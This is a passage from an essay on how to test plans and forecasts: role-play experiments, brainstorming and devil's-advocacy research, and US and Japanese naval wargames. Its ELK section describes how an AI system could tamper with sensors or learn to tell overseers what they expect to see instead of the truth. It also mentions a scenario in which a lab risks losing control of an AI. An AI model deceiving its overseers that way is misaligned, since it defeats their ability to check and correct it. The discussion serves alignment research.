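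Extra thought and experience didn't help the game theorists. Those who spent less than 40 minutes on a forecast were right 34 per cent of the time, while those who took longer were right 30 per cent of the time. Game theorists with under five years' experience did slightly better than those with more. A related study, *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, found that experts on conflict who used their own judgement did little better than novices, and neither group did much better than guessing.

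A single role-play was still wrong 38 per cent of the time, even though the players only had to arrive at one of a few listed outcomes. Green got much better predictions by taking the most common result among the role-plays of each conflict, which was right in seven cases out of eight. The most common forecast among the game theorists was right in only three, so pooling several people's views does not by itself explain role-playing's advantage.

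Outcomes that only a minority of role-play groups reach can be useful as warnings. Armstrong describes a negotiation over journal royalties between the publisher John Wiley and the International Institute of Forecasters. Forecasters using their own judgement estimated a 12 per cent chance that the contract would be cancelled, while role-plays gave a figure of 42 per cent. Both methods made an agreement the more likely outcome, but the contract was cancelled. Someone who had seen the role-plays would have had more reason to prepare for cancellation.

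### Imagining the roles and acting them

These comparisons do not show whether the role-players needed to interact with one another. They may have done better only because each role made them look at the conflict from one party's point of view, which an analyst can also do alone. Green and Armstrong tested this in *Role Thinking* (2011), the most relevant of their studies to the choice between a wargame and solitary analysis. They asked people to think about how each party would see the situation and then predict the decision, which is roughly what a planner does when advised to consider an opponent's point of view.

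Imagining themselves in the roles of the people in a conflict helped forecasters very little in predicting what those people would decide. Across nine conflicts, 103 students made 107 forecasts this way and were right 33 per cent of the time. The 27 naval postgraduates whom the researchers counted as experts made 101 forecasts and were right 31 per cent of the time, while guessing would have been right 28 per cent of the time. When groups of novices acted out the roles in the same conflicts and dealt with each other, their decisions matched the real ones 60 per cent of the time.

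The gap of nearly 30 percentage points is good evidence that acting out a conflict adds something that imagining it doesn't. A role-player has only one side to care about, meets people who want something else, hears their replies and has to settle on a decision. An analyst thinking through the roles does none of this, so the experiment can't separate the effect of facing an opponent from the effects of the other differences.

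The Panalba case suggests that the accuracy of role-playing doesn't come entirely from having an opponent. The players were all on the same board, and they still scored 76 per cent, against 34 per cent for people using their own judgement. Taking a role and reaching a decision with colleagues seems to have been enough to show how such a board would behave. Discussion without roles helped much less. Among the experts using analogies, those who discussed the problem with others were right 42 per cent of the time and those who worked alone 44 per cent, although the first group made only 22 forecasts and the experts decided for themselves how to collaborate.

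### A better way to work alone

Structured analogies narrowed the gap the most. In this method, an expert lists past conflicts that resemble the present one, rates the similarity of each from 0 to 10, and matches each outcome to one of the answer options. The person running the exercise then uses the outcome of the most similar case as the forecast. These forecasts were right 46 per cent of the time on the eight conflicts, compared with 32 per cent for experts who used no formal method.

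Part of the gain came from applying the mechanical rule to the experts' analogies instead of relying on the experts' own predictions. In 22 cases, an expert's prediction contradicted the outcomes of their own analogies. Those predictions were right 25 per cent of the time, while the rule would have been right 45 per cent of the time.

The rule can also mislead, as one questionnaire about the telephone takeover shows. The expert rated a remembered bank takeover 8 for similarity, which led to a forecast that the bid would succeed at about the price offered. The real dispute ended with the sale of the mobile-phone business alone, which corresponded to the outcome of a merger of two facilities that the expert had rated only 3.

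Experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60 per cent of the time, about as often as the role-players. Only 23 forecasts met both conditions, so the figure is uncertain, but it suggests that a well-chosen expert with a disciplined method can sometimes forecast as well without a game. Such experts may be scarce in AI policy because nobody has experience of an international agreement to limit training runs, although people who have worked on arms control or export controls have experience of something similar.

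Role-playing isn't especially expensive. Green estimated that ten role-plays of one conflict would cost about as much as 50 hours of an expert's time, 40 of which would go to writing an accurate description of the conflict. Ten forecasts from game theorists would cost about the same.

### How far to trust the results

Eight conflicts is a small sample. Role-players beat game theorists in all eight, which would happen by luck only once in 256 times if the two methods were equally good. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the eight may not be typical of conflicts in general. Green chose cases for which he could get information, and he accepted that game theorists might do better on other kinds. He also checked whether he had picked cases unusually hard for them. Role-playing removed about the same share of the game theorists' errors in the four conflicts they found easiest (49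 per cent) as in the four they found hardest (45 per cent).

The game theorists may not have used much game theory. Five economics students rated the theorists' explanations for signs of it, and the average rating was 2.2 out of 10. Several of the theorists who declined to take part said that the theory wasn't meant for such predictions. One explained that it helps a player act in his own best interest, but that what people will really do depends on their psychology. So the study compares role-playing with the judgement of people who know game theory, and does not test formal models. Its results also don't apply to algorithms that find a best response in a table of losses, because those solve a different problem.

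Armstrong argued that the design favoured the game theorists. They had volunteered because the subject interested them, knew that Green would publish their names, and could take as long as they liked. Many of the role-players were students who happened to be in class. These advantages make the game theorists' poor results more striking.

Armstrong was not a neutral judge, however. He had collected 36 of the 105 role-plays in earlier work. He also expected reviewers to reject Green's first paper because its results were surprising, so he told Green, with the journal editor's permission, that it would be accepted if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers' substantive concerns. Armstrong disclosed this himself. In 2005, Green wrote that he had found no comparison of this kind by anyone except Armstrong and himself.

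In the five conflicts for which Green ran the role-plays, the players averaged 66 per cent accuracy, against 38 per cent for game theorists and 43 per cent for students using their own judgement. The result therefore doesn't depend on Armstrong's role-plays. But Green and Armstrong both expected role-playing to do well, so a replication by sceptics would be stronger evidence than another study by either of them.

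The role-plays used students, even for parts such as an Iraqi general, though *Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001) recommends players who are somewhat similar to the people they represent. Closer casting made little difference where Green tried it. In eight of the groups in the steel case, he gave the chairman's part to "natural leaders" and the financial and planning parts to people good with numbers. Five of those eight groups forecast correctly, as did five of the other nine. In the nurses' dispute, two groups included experienced negotiators, managers and mediators. Neither had reached an agreement after an hour and a half, but both correctly predicted what the settlement would have been.

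Students might also have done well in the Euphrates case because they preferred a peaceful ending. The football dispute counts against this, since the right answer there was a long strike. Six of ten groups predicted this, compared with only 13 per cent of students using their own judgement.

But the football briefs also show how a designer can steer a role-play. They told both sides to hold strongly to their position and to regard the other side's comments as "hogwash" and propaganda, which makes deadlock more likely. The game theorists read the same briefs and were right only 29 per cent of the time, so the wording didn't make the answer obvious. It could still have influenced people who had to act on it more than people who only read it. For six of the eight conflicts, the researchers also drew up the answer options after the conflict had ended. Anyone writing briefs for a game about a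 future crisis lacks that hindsight and may misjudge how stubborn the parties will be.

### When a role makes forecasts worse

Taking a side can also distort a person's judgement. Green cites an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which people read the same material about a legal dispute and estimated a fair judgment. Their estimates favoured the side they expected to represent, whether complainant or defendant.

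Research on sales forecasting has found similar effects. In *Influence of differentiated roles on group forecasting accuracy*, Önkal, Lawrence and Sayım (2011) put 72 business students into groups of three, each with a marketing director, a production director and a forecasting executive. Each group could adjust a statistical forecast, which the researchers had sometimes raised or lowered by 15 per cent. The players' adjustments differed by role much as those of real departments do, and the groups tended to favour optimistic figures. *Wisdom of group forecasts* (Önkal, Sayım and Lawrence, 2012) compared role-playing groups with groups that had no roles, and found that role-players were less inclined to agree with the group's forecast and were strongly committed to their parts. In another experiment, *Coordinating judgmental forecasting*, departmental roles led people to deliberately bias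 their forecasts by 8 per cent, and incentives tied to the role raised this to 14 per cent.

These findings are compatible with Green's, because the tasks differ. The number of washing machines customers will buy doesn't depend on what the marketing director wants, so her partisanship is a source of error. A pay settlement does depend on what each side wants and will accept, so a forecast has to account for their partisanship. In a game about AI, the team playing a company may therefore predict well whether such a company would hide a training run, but predict poorly how long the run would take. Organisers would do better to get the time estimate from someone neutral.

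### Predicting a choice and inventing one

All of Green's forecasters chose from a list that contained the real decision. In the Euphrates case, Iraq might have asked the Soviet Union, which had built the dam and had ties to both governments, to put pressure on Syria. A group that thought of this would still have had to choose one of the listed options (water, bombs or war). Green said he was not testing how useful the methods were for generating strategic ideas.

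The experiments therefore support only part of the case for wargames. In the treaty example, they support using a wargame to predict which of the known ways of cheating a country is likely to choose, so that a planner can focus on that one instead of preparing equally for all of them. They provide no evidence on whether a live opponent would think of a method the planner had missed, such as renting computing time abroad.

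Green also wanted tests on unresolved conflicts, so that nobody could write the options with the outcome in mind. Such tests would now also allow a fair comparison between role-players and AI forecasting systems. Role-players would probably find a capable AI forecaster harder to beat than a student working alone for fifteen minutes. But the AI might recognise the old cases, such as the Euphrates conflict, despite the invented names, because the descriptions have been online for more than twenty years. Green could ask people whether they had recognised a conflict and discard their answers if they had, but a language model's answer to that question would be less reliable.

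A fair test of invention would have to drop the list of options and count the weaknesses people find in a plan, with and without an opponent. Experiments on criticism and on generating ideas come closer to this.

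## Criticising a plan without playing a game

In most experiments, brainstorming groups have thought up fewer ideas than the same number of people working separately. Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, had claimed in 1957 that the average person thinks up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments that compared the two methods. The experimenters pooled the ideas of the people working separately and removed the duplicates. Those people had more ideas than the groups in 18 of the experiments, and there was no difference in the other four, all of which used pairs.

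In Diehl and Stroebe's first experiment, 48 schoolboys in Tübingen had 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign guest workers. Among boys who expected the experimenters to judge them individually, four working alone produced 84 different ideas between them, while four around a table produced 32. The boys working alone also had 13 good ideas, judged by originality and feasibility, against 3 for those at the table. Average quality was about the same, so the boys working alone had more good ideas because they had more ideas.

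Most of the loss seems to come from taking turns to speak. Diehl and Stroebe showed this by asking 60 students, in various arrangements, how Germany could reduce unemployment. Some sat in separate rooms with lights that showed when somebody else was talking, and had to wait until the lights were off to speak.

| Arrangement | Different ideas from four people |
|---|---|
| One room, ordinary discussion | 56 |
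| Separate rooms, taking turns, hearing the others | 38 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, not hearing the others | 46 |
| Separate rooms, lights on but free to speak at any time | 103 |
| Alone, no lights | 106 |

Each arrangement had only three groups of four, so the differences among the first three rows could easily be chance. The gap between taking turns and speaking freely is much larger. Lack of time doesn't explain it, because the groups in one room talked for only 73 per cent of the session. Diehl and Stroebe suspect that people can hold only a few ideas in mind while they wait, and so don't develop new ones. They suggest letting group members write their ideas down.

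A wargame team could therefore begin each turn with every player silently listing possible moves before anyone discusses them. The players may not see the need, because what Stroebe and Diehl call an "illusion of group effectivity" keeps people believing in group discussion, although even the best remedies have only brought group members up to the level they reach alone. The experiments do not show that one analyst can replace a team, since they compared four people working apart with four people working together.

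People can also come up with fewer ideas when they are being watched. Diehl and Stroebe asked students working alone to suggest ways to improve life in the suburbs. The average fell from 63 ideas to 31 when they told students that judges behind a one-way mirror would rate the suggestions. In a later experiment, the threat of judgement made little difference to students who expected the experimenters to assess only their group's combined output. An organiser who wants analysts in the room could promise that the record won't attribute ideas to individual players.

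Teams discard some ideas later, when they pick a move. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel, 2014) reports that people choosing among ideas prefer feasible ones to original ones. A team looking for an unexpected attack may well think of one and then discard it at this stage, which is a good reason to keep the players' written lists.

### Assigned critics and sincere ones

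People who are brainstorming aren't allowed to criticise ideas, so we can learn little from these experiments about what happens when somebody attacks a plan. Management researchers have studied two ways of criticising a plan. A devil's advocate criticises it without offering another. In dialectical inquiry, someone builds a rival plan on the opposite of the original plan's main assumptions, and the decision-makers then hear a debate between the two. In the data-centre example, a devil's advocate would object to the government's register because a company could split its training run across several small sites. Someone using dialectical inquiry would assume that companies can split their runs and draft a rule that works anyway.

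Researchers often test these techniques on written business cases. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, for example, participants recommended strategies for a company after receiving an expert's analysis, a devil's advocate treatment or a dialectical one, in writing or on videotape. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that in earlier research groups performed better with either technique than when they relied on experts without any conflict.

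Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies and found that experiments favour devil's advocacy, while case and field studies in organisations support dialectical inquiry. The participants were mostly students in the experiments and practising managers in the field studies. The field results are hard to give much weight because there is rarely a second company that faced the same decision without the technique. The experiments leave out the leaders who run such discussions in real organisations.

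In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. The groups that used a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans. Before the first turn, a wargame team needs to get its assumptions right more than anything else, so written criticism of them is probably worth the delay.

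Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, has tested whether it matters if critics believe their own criticism. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant read arguments about how much compensation to award. The arguments supposedly came from other people, but the experimenters had written them all beforehand. Two of the supposed people agreed with the participant that the amount should be low. A third, person B, either agreed too or argued for a high amount. When B disagreed, B was presented as either giving a true opinion or playing a role the experimenter had assigned, and the arguments were the same in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case.

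Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier comparison of devil's advocates with sincere dissenters, the devil's advocates mainly led people to think of more support for what they already believed. In their own experiment, they measured the number and quality of people's solutions. They also varied whether participants knew the devil's advocate's real opinion and, if so, whether it matched the assigned position. Sincere dissent did better than all three versions of devil's advocacy. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that a real difference of belief stimulates other people's thinking, and that nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending.

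This is awkward for wargames, because most red teams are pretending. Role-players in Green and Armstrong's experiments predicted real decisions well even though they were acting assigned parts. But Nemeth measured how an objection affects the people who hear it, and there an assigned opponent may be at a disadvantage. A game may make up for some of this because the red team's moves have consequences. If the inspectors find nothing, the government team has to respond, whether or not anyone sincerely believes that companies would split their training runs. Nemeth's experiments had no such consequences, so they don't show how much this helps. The easiest precaution is to have someone who really thinks a treaty is unenforceable play the country that cheats.

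### Builder and breaker

Some AI researchers have turned criticism of a plan into a written game with strict rules. The best-known example is in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make advanced AI systems behave as people intend. A "builder" proposes a way to train an AI system, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which the training would go wrong. The builder can dispute the situation or ask for more detail. If the situation holds up, the builder has to propose something new.

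Their problem concerns an imaginary vault that uses AI to protect a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose predicted footage people like. But people will also like the footage if the actions replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must contain some information about the tampering, or it couldn't predict the footage correctly. ARC wants to train a "reporter" that uses this information to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

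The builder first suggests training the reporter on cases so simple that people are sure of the answers, hoping it will also answer hard questions honestly. The breaker replies that the reporter might instead learn to give the answer a human would give after watching the footage. On the simple cases that answer is always right, so training can't distinguish this "human simulator" from an honest reporter. Once the tampering is too clever for people to notice, the human simulator will say the diamond is safe.

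To repair the strategy, the builder has a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the correct answers. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws, and the operator exploits one that an observer overlooks. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets the answer wrong in training. But the breaker can describe a reporter that reasons like an exceptionally thorough human and checks all hundred flaws. That reporter would answer correctly in training but still miss any attack that depends on physics no human understands.

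The builder next tries to repair the plan by having AI assistants teach people the missing science, so that operators can stage more sophisticated attacks. ARC assumes for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and capable. The breaker answers that the predictor learned what it knows through gradient descent, the automatic adjustment of a network to reduce its errors, which may take far less computing power than discovering the same facts in a form people can follow. With any feasible amount of computing power, people would still know less than the predictor.

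The builder then proposes using a similar automatic search to find the changes to people's own picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. The breaker answers that the most predictive picture may contain nothing recognisable as a diamond or a robber. People who adopted it could predict the footage and still be unable to tell whether anyone had stolen the diamond. Christiano and colleagues treat this mismatch of concepts as a crucial part of the problem.

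Three repairs did not produce a working strategy. When ARC announced a competition for new ideas in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it could still describe a way each strategy it had thought of could fail. But the exchange narrowed the problem considerably. It began with the familiar objection that people can be fooled and ended with a specific difficulty that remains even if people have excellent AI assistants.

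The builder and breaker can be the same person. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, writes in *My research methodology* (2021) that his research basically consists of alternating between proposing a plausible algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. He finds this fast because it is often easier to think of one failure story than to work out how an algorithm behaves in practice. He doesn't expect it to replace experiments, and he thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that no big theoretical insights were coming, so only empirical work would matter.

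A breaker in ARC's exchange may use any possible situation, however unlikely, because the aim is a strategy that works in the worst case. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, defended the method in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022). A commenter objected that it pushes people to guard against one speculative danger after another until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". The commenter thought a simple training method might work under the right conditions, and wanted researchers to look for those conditions by experiment before abandoning it. Demski replied that the builder is free to make that argument, but acknowledged that people may treat counterexamples as more decisive than they are. The objection seems right about how people are likely to use the method, even if the rules allow them to use it better.

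### Scenario scrutiny

Policies are harder to define than training methods, and a critic may not know what a vague policy would involve. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025), by AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, proposes that anyone recommending an AI policy should try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. If they can't, the policy probably has a serious flaw.

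The group found such a flaw in its own plan. It was writing a story about how the US government should act, and wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had a system that outperformed human programmers. Each government would need to check that the other had stopped, but much of the technology for doing so didn't exist. The group therefore added an earlier crash programme to develop it, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", named after the American effort to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. This also changed the group's current priorities, because the programme has to come before the agreement that relies on it.

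Writing a story may also show that a policy has little effect on the outcome. The AI Futures Project imagines a law that makes AI developers liable for harm. An American company develops a system that speeds up its research fifty-fold but may not share its makers' goals, while a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The company can carry on and risk losing control, or stop and lose its lead, and legal liability hardly affects the decision. The group accepts that liability might matter more in a story about criminals misusing AI, or as a small part of a larger package.

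Authors find these problems by repeatedly asking what happens next, and whether every actor has already done what best serves its interests given what the others are doing. To answer the second question, an author searches for each actor's best response in their head. A reader of the post objected that national leaders often act out of pride or on a whim. The AI Futures Project doesn't require everyone in a story to be rational, but it wants authors to give a reason when somebody passes up an obvious advantage.

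Scenario scrutiny is much easier to pass than ARC's test, in which a single failure defeats a builder's strategy. A policy passes scenario scrutiny if its author can write one plausible story in which it succeeds. The AI Futures Project regards this as a minimum, like requiring a blueprint from a construction company that wants a contract. It also warns that people tend to find an event more likely after imagining it in detail, so an author may become overconfident in the story. The group recommends writing several stories with different starting conditions.

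Stories written by somebody else could also help. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the UK government's science office (GO-Science) in June 2026, describes five futures based on different combinations of six major uncertainties. It leaves out any action by the UK government so that officials can use the scenarios to test their own policies. An official who does this at least can't choose a future that suits the policy.

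### Compared with a live game

One researcher can criticise a plan in writing, without an umpire or a second team. The AI Futures Project thinks that even a one-page scenario is better than nothing.

Criticising a plan without playing a game also leaves time for precision. In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes an attack on one of his proposals in which an AI system simulates the world atom by atom. He then noticed that this was impossible, because the computer running the simulation would have to simulate itself. A less extreme version of the attack avoided the contradiction and still defeated the proposal. In a live game, an umpire would have had minutes to decide whether to allow an impossible attack or reject it and hide a real weakness. Scenarios are precise about who does what and when, but they handle uncertainty badly. An author can hardly write that the government nationalises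 AI "with 38% probability" and then continue the story.

ARC's exchange needs no note-takers, because the proposals and counterexamples are already in writing. The counterexamples form the list of past attacks that repeated repair depends on in the formal model. ARC used this list in its competition, giving prizes only to proposals that overcame every counterexample so far. A finished scenario is a poorer record. Readers of the story about the pause would see the verification programme but not the mistake that led to it, unless the authors told them.

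The competition also gives some idea of how much outsiders add. It attracted 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. A few researchers criticising their own ideas had therefore anticipated most of what the entrants suggested. However, the entrants started from ARC's report, which may have led them towards the same ideas. ARC had also asked them mainly to build strategies, and people asked only to break ARC's strategies might have found more that was new to it.

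Scenario writers are more tempted to favour their own plan than ARC's researchers are, because they choose how every rival responds to their policy and want the story to end well. ARC's rules partly offset this temptation by treating the discovery of a failure as progress. Demski describes builder and breaker as colleagues with a common goal, each responsible for avoiding a different kind of error. But a person who plays both parts can't sincerely disagree with themselves, and Nemeth's results suggest that sincere disagreement is what makes people think again.

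For a technical proposal like ARC's, written criticism may provide most of what a live game could, because the breaker only has to describe how training might go wrong and nobody needs to guess how a foreign government will interpret a gesture. Policies between rival states do require such guesses, and the AI Futures Project runs live games partly because players who pursue their own roles' interests produce more realistic stories. In its story about a pause, a Chinese team might object that American verification devices could also be used for spying. The project's writers could easily think of that objection themselves, but they would find it much harder to judge alone whether China would refuse the devices, bargain over them, or accept them and move its most important work somewhere else.

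## What military wargames foresaw and what they missed

Armed forces have sometimes gamed a plan and then fought the enemy it was meant for, so historians can compare the players' counterplans with what the real enemy did. The largest record of this kind comes from the US Naval War College, where histories survive of 318 games played between the world wars. In 127 of the 136 strategic games, the American fleet ("Blue") fought Japan ("Orange"). Students played both sides. The class of 1932 spent 304 of its 326 days on games.

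### Crossing the Pacific

Until 1933, the US Navy planned to relieve the Philippines, then under American rule, in a single voyage. If Japan invaded the islands, the American fleet would gather at Hawaii and steam nearly 5,000 nautical miles west with its supply ships. The plan became known as the "through ticket to Manila".

The students playing Japan tried to wear down the American fleet on its way with submarines, destroyers and aircraft. They aimed for damage below the waterline because American ships in the Philippines, unlike Japanese ships, could not go home for repairs. These attacks did severe damage in games from 1927 onwards. Slow supply ships had held the American fleet to 11 knots or less, which made it an easy target for submarines, so for the main game of 1933 the college tried giving it supply ships that could make 14 knots.

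Captain Wilbur Van Auken of the Naval War College's research department described the result in *Operations Problem IV-1933* (1933). Ernest King, who later led the US Navy in the Second World War, commanded Blue. The staff thought King's own plan wouldn't make an interesting game, so he agreed to play a different one, which took the fleet south of the Japanese-held islands. He left Hawaii and turned south the next day, and Orange lost track of him for a week. Orange's commander had been convinced that Blue would take a northerly course.

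Orange found the fleet again on 8 December, but Blue changed course and spoiled Orange's first massed torpedo attack. A second attack four nights later succeeded. By the end, Blue had lost one aircraft carrier and more than 30 destroyers. Three of its battleships had been sunk or badly slowed, and twelve of its heavy cruisers had been sunk, disabled or seriously damaged. Orange lost the use of 14 cruisers and nearly three quarters of its destroyers. The faster supply ships had hardly helped, since Blue's losses were about the same as in earlier years.

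Each commander still thought his own fleet was stronger, and Van Auken wouldn't say who would have won. But Blue was sailing towards islands where it had no secure base, and he didn't expect Manila to hold out for more than two weeks. He doubted that the country would back such an expedition at all. The organisers had also assumed that an admiral 4,000 miles away could direct Orange's search accurately by radio. Without that assumption, Van Auken thought, Blue would probably have reached the western Pacific undisturbed.

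The naval historian Norman Friedman believes this game changed American strategy. In *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026), a recorded Hoover Institution discussion, he says that Van Auken's account went to the Chief of Naval Operations, who replaced the single voyage with a step-by-step advance. The US Navy fought the real war that way. In *Winning a Future War* (2018), Friedman argues that the college's games contributed enormously and perhaps decisively to victory.

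Van Auken's report is weaker evidence than this suggests, because it lists the obstacles to the voyage but doesn't propose the step-by-step plan. Friedman himself recalls an army officer saying that the army had always known Manila would fall before the fleet arrived. So the game may have done less to discover the weakness than to show it to someone who could change the plan. An unsigned essay for the Hoover Institution says the games had influence mainly through the officers they taught, rather than through any single decision.

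Later games started from the new strategy. In 1935 Blue advanced through the Japanese-held islands and built a base at Truk, and in a 1938 game it advanced through Eniwetok and Ponape to Truk. The players had foreseen the right kind of campaign but not its route, since in the real war American forces captured Eniwetok but bypassed Ponape and Truk.

### What Nimitz remembered

Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, told students at the college in 1960 that they and their predecessors had replayed the war with Japan in so many ways that "nothing that happened during the War was a surprise". A better-known version of the remark makes an exception for the kamikazes, Japanese pilots who crashed their aircraft into ships. John Scott Logel, who teaches at the college, says in the Hoover Institution discussion that this version emerged from letters Nimitz and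 the college exchanged in 1962.

Taken literally, the remark is wrong. Friedman says that in the college's main scenario the war always began with an invasion of the Philippines, and in 1933 Blue's whole fleet was waiting safely at Hawaii. The real war began with an attack on the fleet at Pearl Harbor. The players also didn't know how good Japanese torpedoes were. The games' damage rules left out lucky hits, so a ship like the British battlecruiser Hood, which blew up in 1941, would have survived. The college also prepared its students for a war with Britain that never came. Of 106 games about single battles, 52 were against the British navy and 49 against Japan.

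Night torpedo attacks were prominent in the games, but foreseeing them didn't ensure that the navy was ready. In August 1942, Japanese cruisers surprised an Allied force at night off Savo Island, near Guadalcanal, and sank four heavy cruisers.

Nimitz's impression is still easy to understand, because after 127 games of a campaign against Japan, almost anything that happened in the real war would resemble something from one of them. But before the war, nobody could have known which games to trust.

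### Midway and the umpire's dice

In early May 1942, Japan's navy held a wargame aboard the battleship Yamato to test its plan to attack Midway, an American atoll north-west of Hawaii. The Japanese meant to seize the atoll and destroy the American aircraft carriers when they came to defend it. They assumed the carriers would still be at Pearl Harbor when the attack began and would need three days to arrive. The chief umpire was Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, whose own staff had drawn up the plan.

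During the game, American bombers from Midway attacked the Japanese carriers. An umpire threw dice and ruled that they had scored nine hits, sinking Akagi and Kaga. Ugaki reduced the hits to three, which saved Akagi. Kaga still counted as sunk, but it reappeared in a game about the next campaign. In the actual battle a month later, American aircraft sank both ships, along with the other two carriers in the attacking force.

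This story is famous but uncertain. It comes from a book by two Japanese officers, Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya. The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) points out that no other account confirms it, and that Fuchida made false claims elsewhere, such as that he had attended Japan's surrender. The museum calls Fuchida the only eyewitness, but the blog post *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* (2011) quotes a passage from the book that names Okumiya as the umpire who threw the dice, which makes him a second witness, though not an independent one. The post also suggests that the two men may have been shifting blame onto Ugaki, who had died in 1945.

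Even if the story is true, Ugaki was probably right about the bombers. In the game they attacked from high altitude, and when B-17s from Midway did the same in the real battle, they didn't hit a single ship. Dive bombers from the American carriers did the fatal damage.

A worse failure concerned the American carriers. Hanson (2016), in *Improving Operational Wargaming*, reports that Yamamoto, the commander of the Japanese fleet, asked what would happen if they attacked while the Japanese aircraft were away bombing Midway. An air officer answered with a slogan that meant roughly "We'll wipe them out!" Yamamoto wasn't satisfied and ordered the carrier force to keep half of its bombers in reserve, armed with torpedoes. The game had exposed the danger and led to a precaution, but the carrier force didn't follow the order in the battle. Robert Rubel, a former chair of the Naval War College's wargaming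 department, argues in a passage quoted in *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* that the planners should at least have searched more widely for American carriers. In his view, they avoided the question because it undermined a plan built on surprise and they had no time to start again.

Japan had another warning in late May, just before its carriers sailed. In a second round of games, the American carriers did come out to fight, and Japan lost one carrier and had two damaged, a result nobody seems to have overturned.

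A more dramatic version of the story deserves little trust. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-006-1* states that the officer playing the Americans did exactly what Nimitz later did, and that the umpire ruled his moves impossible. According to the blog post, this claim comes from a 1946 pamphlet that repeated it second-hand without naming a source.

### Millennium Challenge and the restored fleet

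In 2002 the US military spent $250 million on Millennium Challenge, a wargame meant to test a new concept, Rapid Decisive Operations. The American side, Blue, planned to overwhelm a weaker Middle Eastern enemy quickly. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general, commanded the enemy side, Red. He struck first, with missiles and swarms of small boats, and sank most of the American fleet on the first day.

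The umpires of Millennium Challenge refloated the ships and restarted the game. Hanson accepts that they had to, because the game had other training objectives. It was also an experiment and a live exercise, and losing the fleet on the first day would have ended all three. Hanson argues that umpires may change a result if they record what they changed and why, so that the lesson of the original result is not lost.

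The organisers' next decisions are harder to defend. They didn't let Red's anti-aircraft batteries oppose Blue's landing, and they bypassed Van Riper by giving orders directly to his chief of staff. He eventually stepped down and called the game "a sham intended to prove what they wanted to prove". The organisers replied that he had exceeded his role, and senior officials denied any undue influence. Blue's commander, General B. B. Bell, defended Van Riper's methods and saw them as a chance to learn.

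After refloating the ships to continue the exercise, the organisers could have asked Blue how it would approach a hostile coast after such an attack, and let Red try to defeat the new plan. Because of the restrictions, Blue's later success showed little about whether it had solved the problem.

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 and captured Baghdad in about three weeks. Iraq never attempted an attack on the fleet like Van Riper's, but irregular fighters caused unexpected trouble. The press quoted General William Wallace, who commanded the US Army's V Corps, as saying that this wasn't the enemy his troops had wargamed against, though Hanson says reporters took the remark out of context. The remark fits Van Riper's general point that an enemy may not fight as expected, but it doesn't show that his attack would have worked.

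### Vietnam and the warning that changed nothing

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff ran two games about Vietnam in 1964, Sigma I in April and Sigma II in September. Blue planned to bomb North Vietnam with increasing intensity until it stopped supporting the insurgents in the South. Red responded by sending more men and supplies south. Bombing had limited effect on a mainly agricultural country, and Blue was drawn towards committing large numbers of ground troops.

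The government went ahead with gradual bombing anyway. Sustained attacks on the North began in March 1965, and the first American combat units landed that month. By the end of the year, the United States had more than 180,000 troops in Vietnam. North Vietnam kept fighting, much as Red had.

The warning from the Sigma games didn't change policy, even though nobody overruled an umpire or restrained Red. It also reached the right people, since the players in Sigma II included McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the US Air Force. This casts doubt on a common remedy, which is to involve senior leaders in the games. Dougherty, in *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames*, discusses games before Covid-19 that anticipated many of the pandemic's problems but had little effect, and he urges senior leaders to take part in games themselves. Rubel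 (2019), in *The Medium Is the Message*, wants the officials who commission a game to play in it, or at least watch, and names admirals who started new programmes after doing so.

One reason may be that the games showed a plan failing without establishing what would work better. LeMay, who favoured much heavier bombing, could blame the plan for being too gradual. Others could conclude that the United States should send troops sooner, or stay out. A game in which Blue revised its plan and Red attacked the new version would have tested these alternatives more thoroughly. Similarly, an official who sees an AI treaty fail in a game can take the failure as a reason for stricter inspections or for having no treaty.

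### Why the famous games are a biased sample

People remember a wargame when it resembles a later disaster or causes a scandal, so wargames can seem to predict failures even when their warnings are random. Suppose that navies game 100 plans, that 20 of the plans later fail, and that each game gives a warning or not on the toss of a coin. About ten of the failed plans will have had a warning, and it will look as if commanders ignored good advice. About 40 of the successful plans will have had one too, but hardly anyone will look those up.

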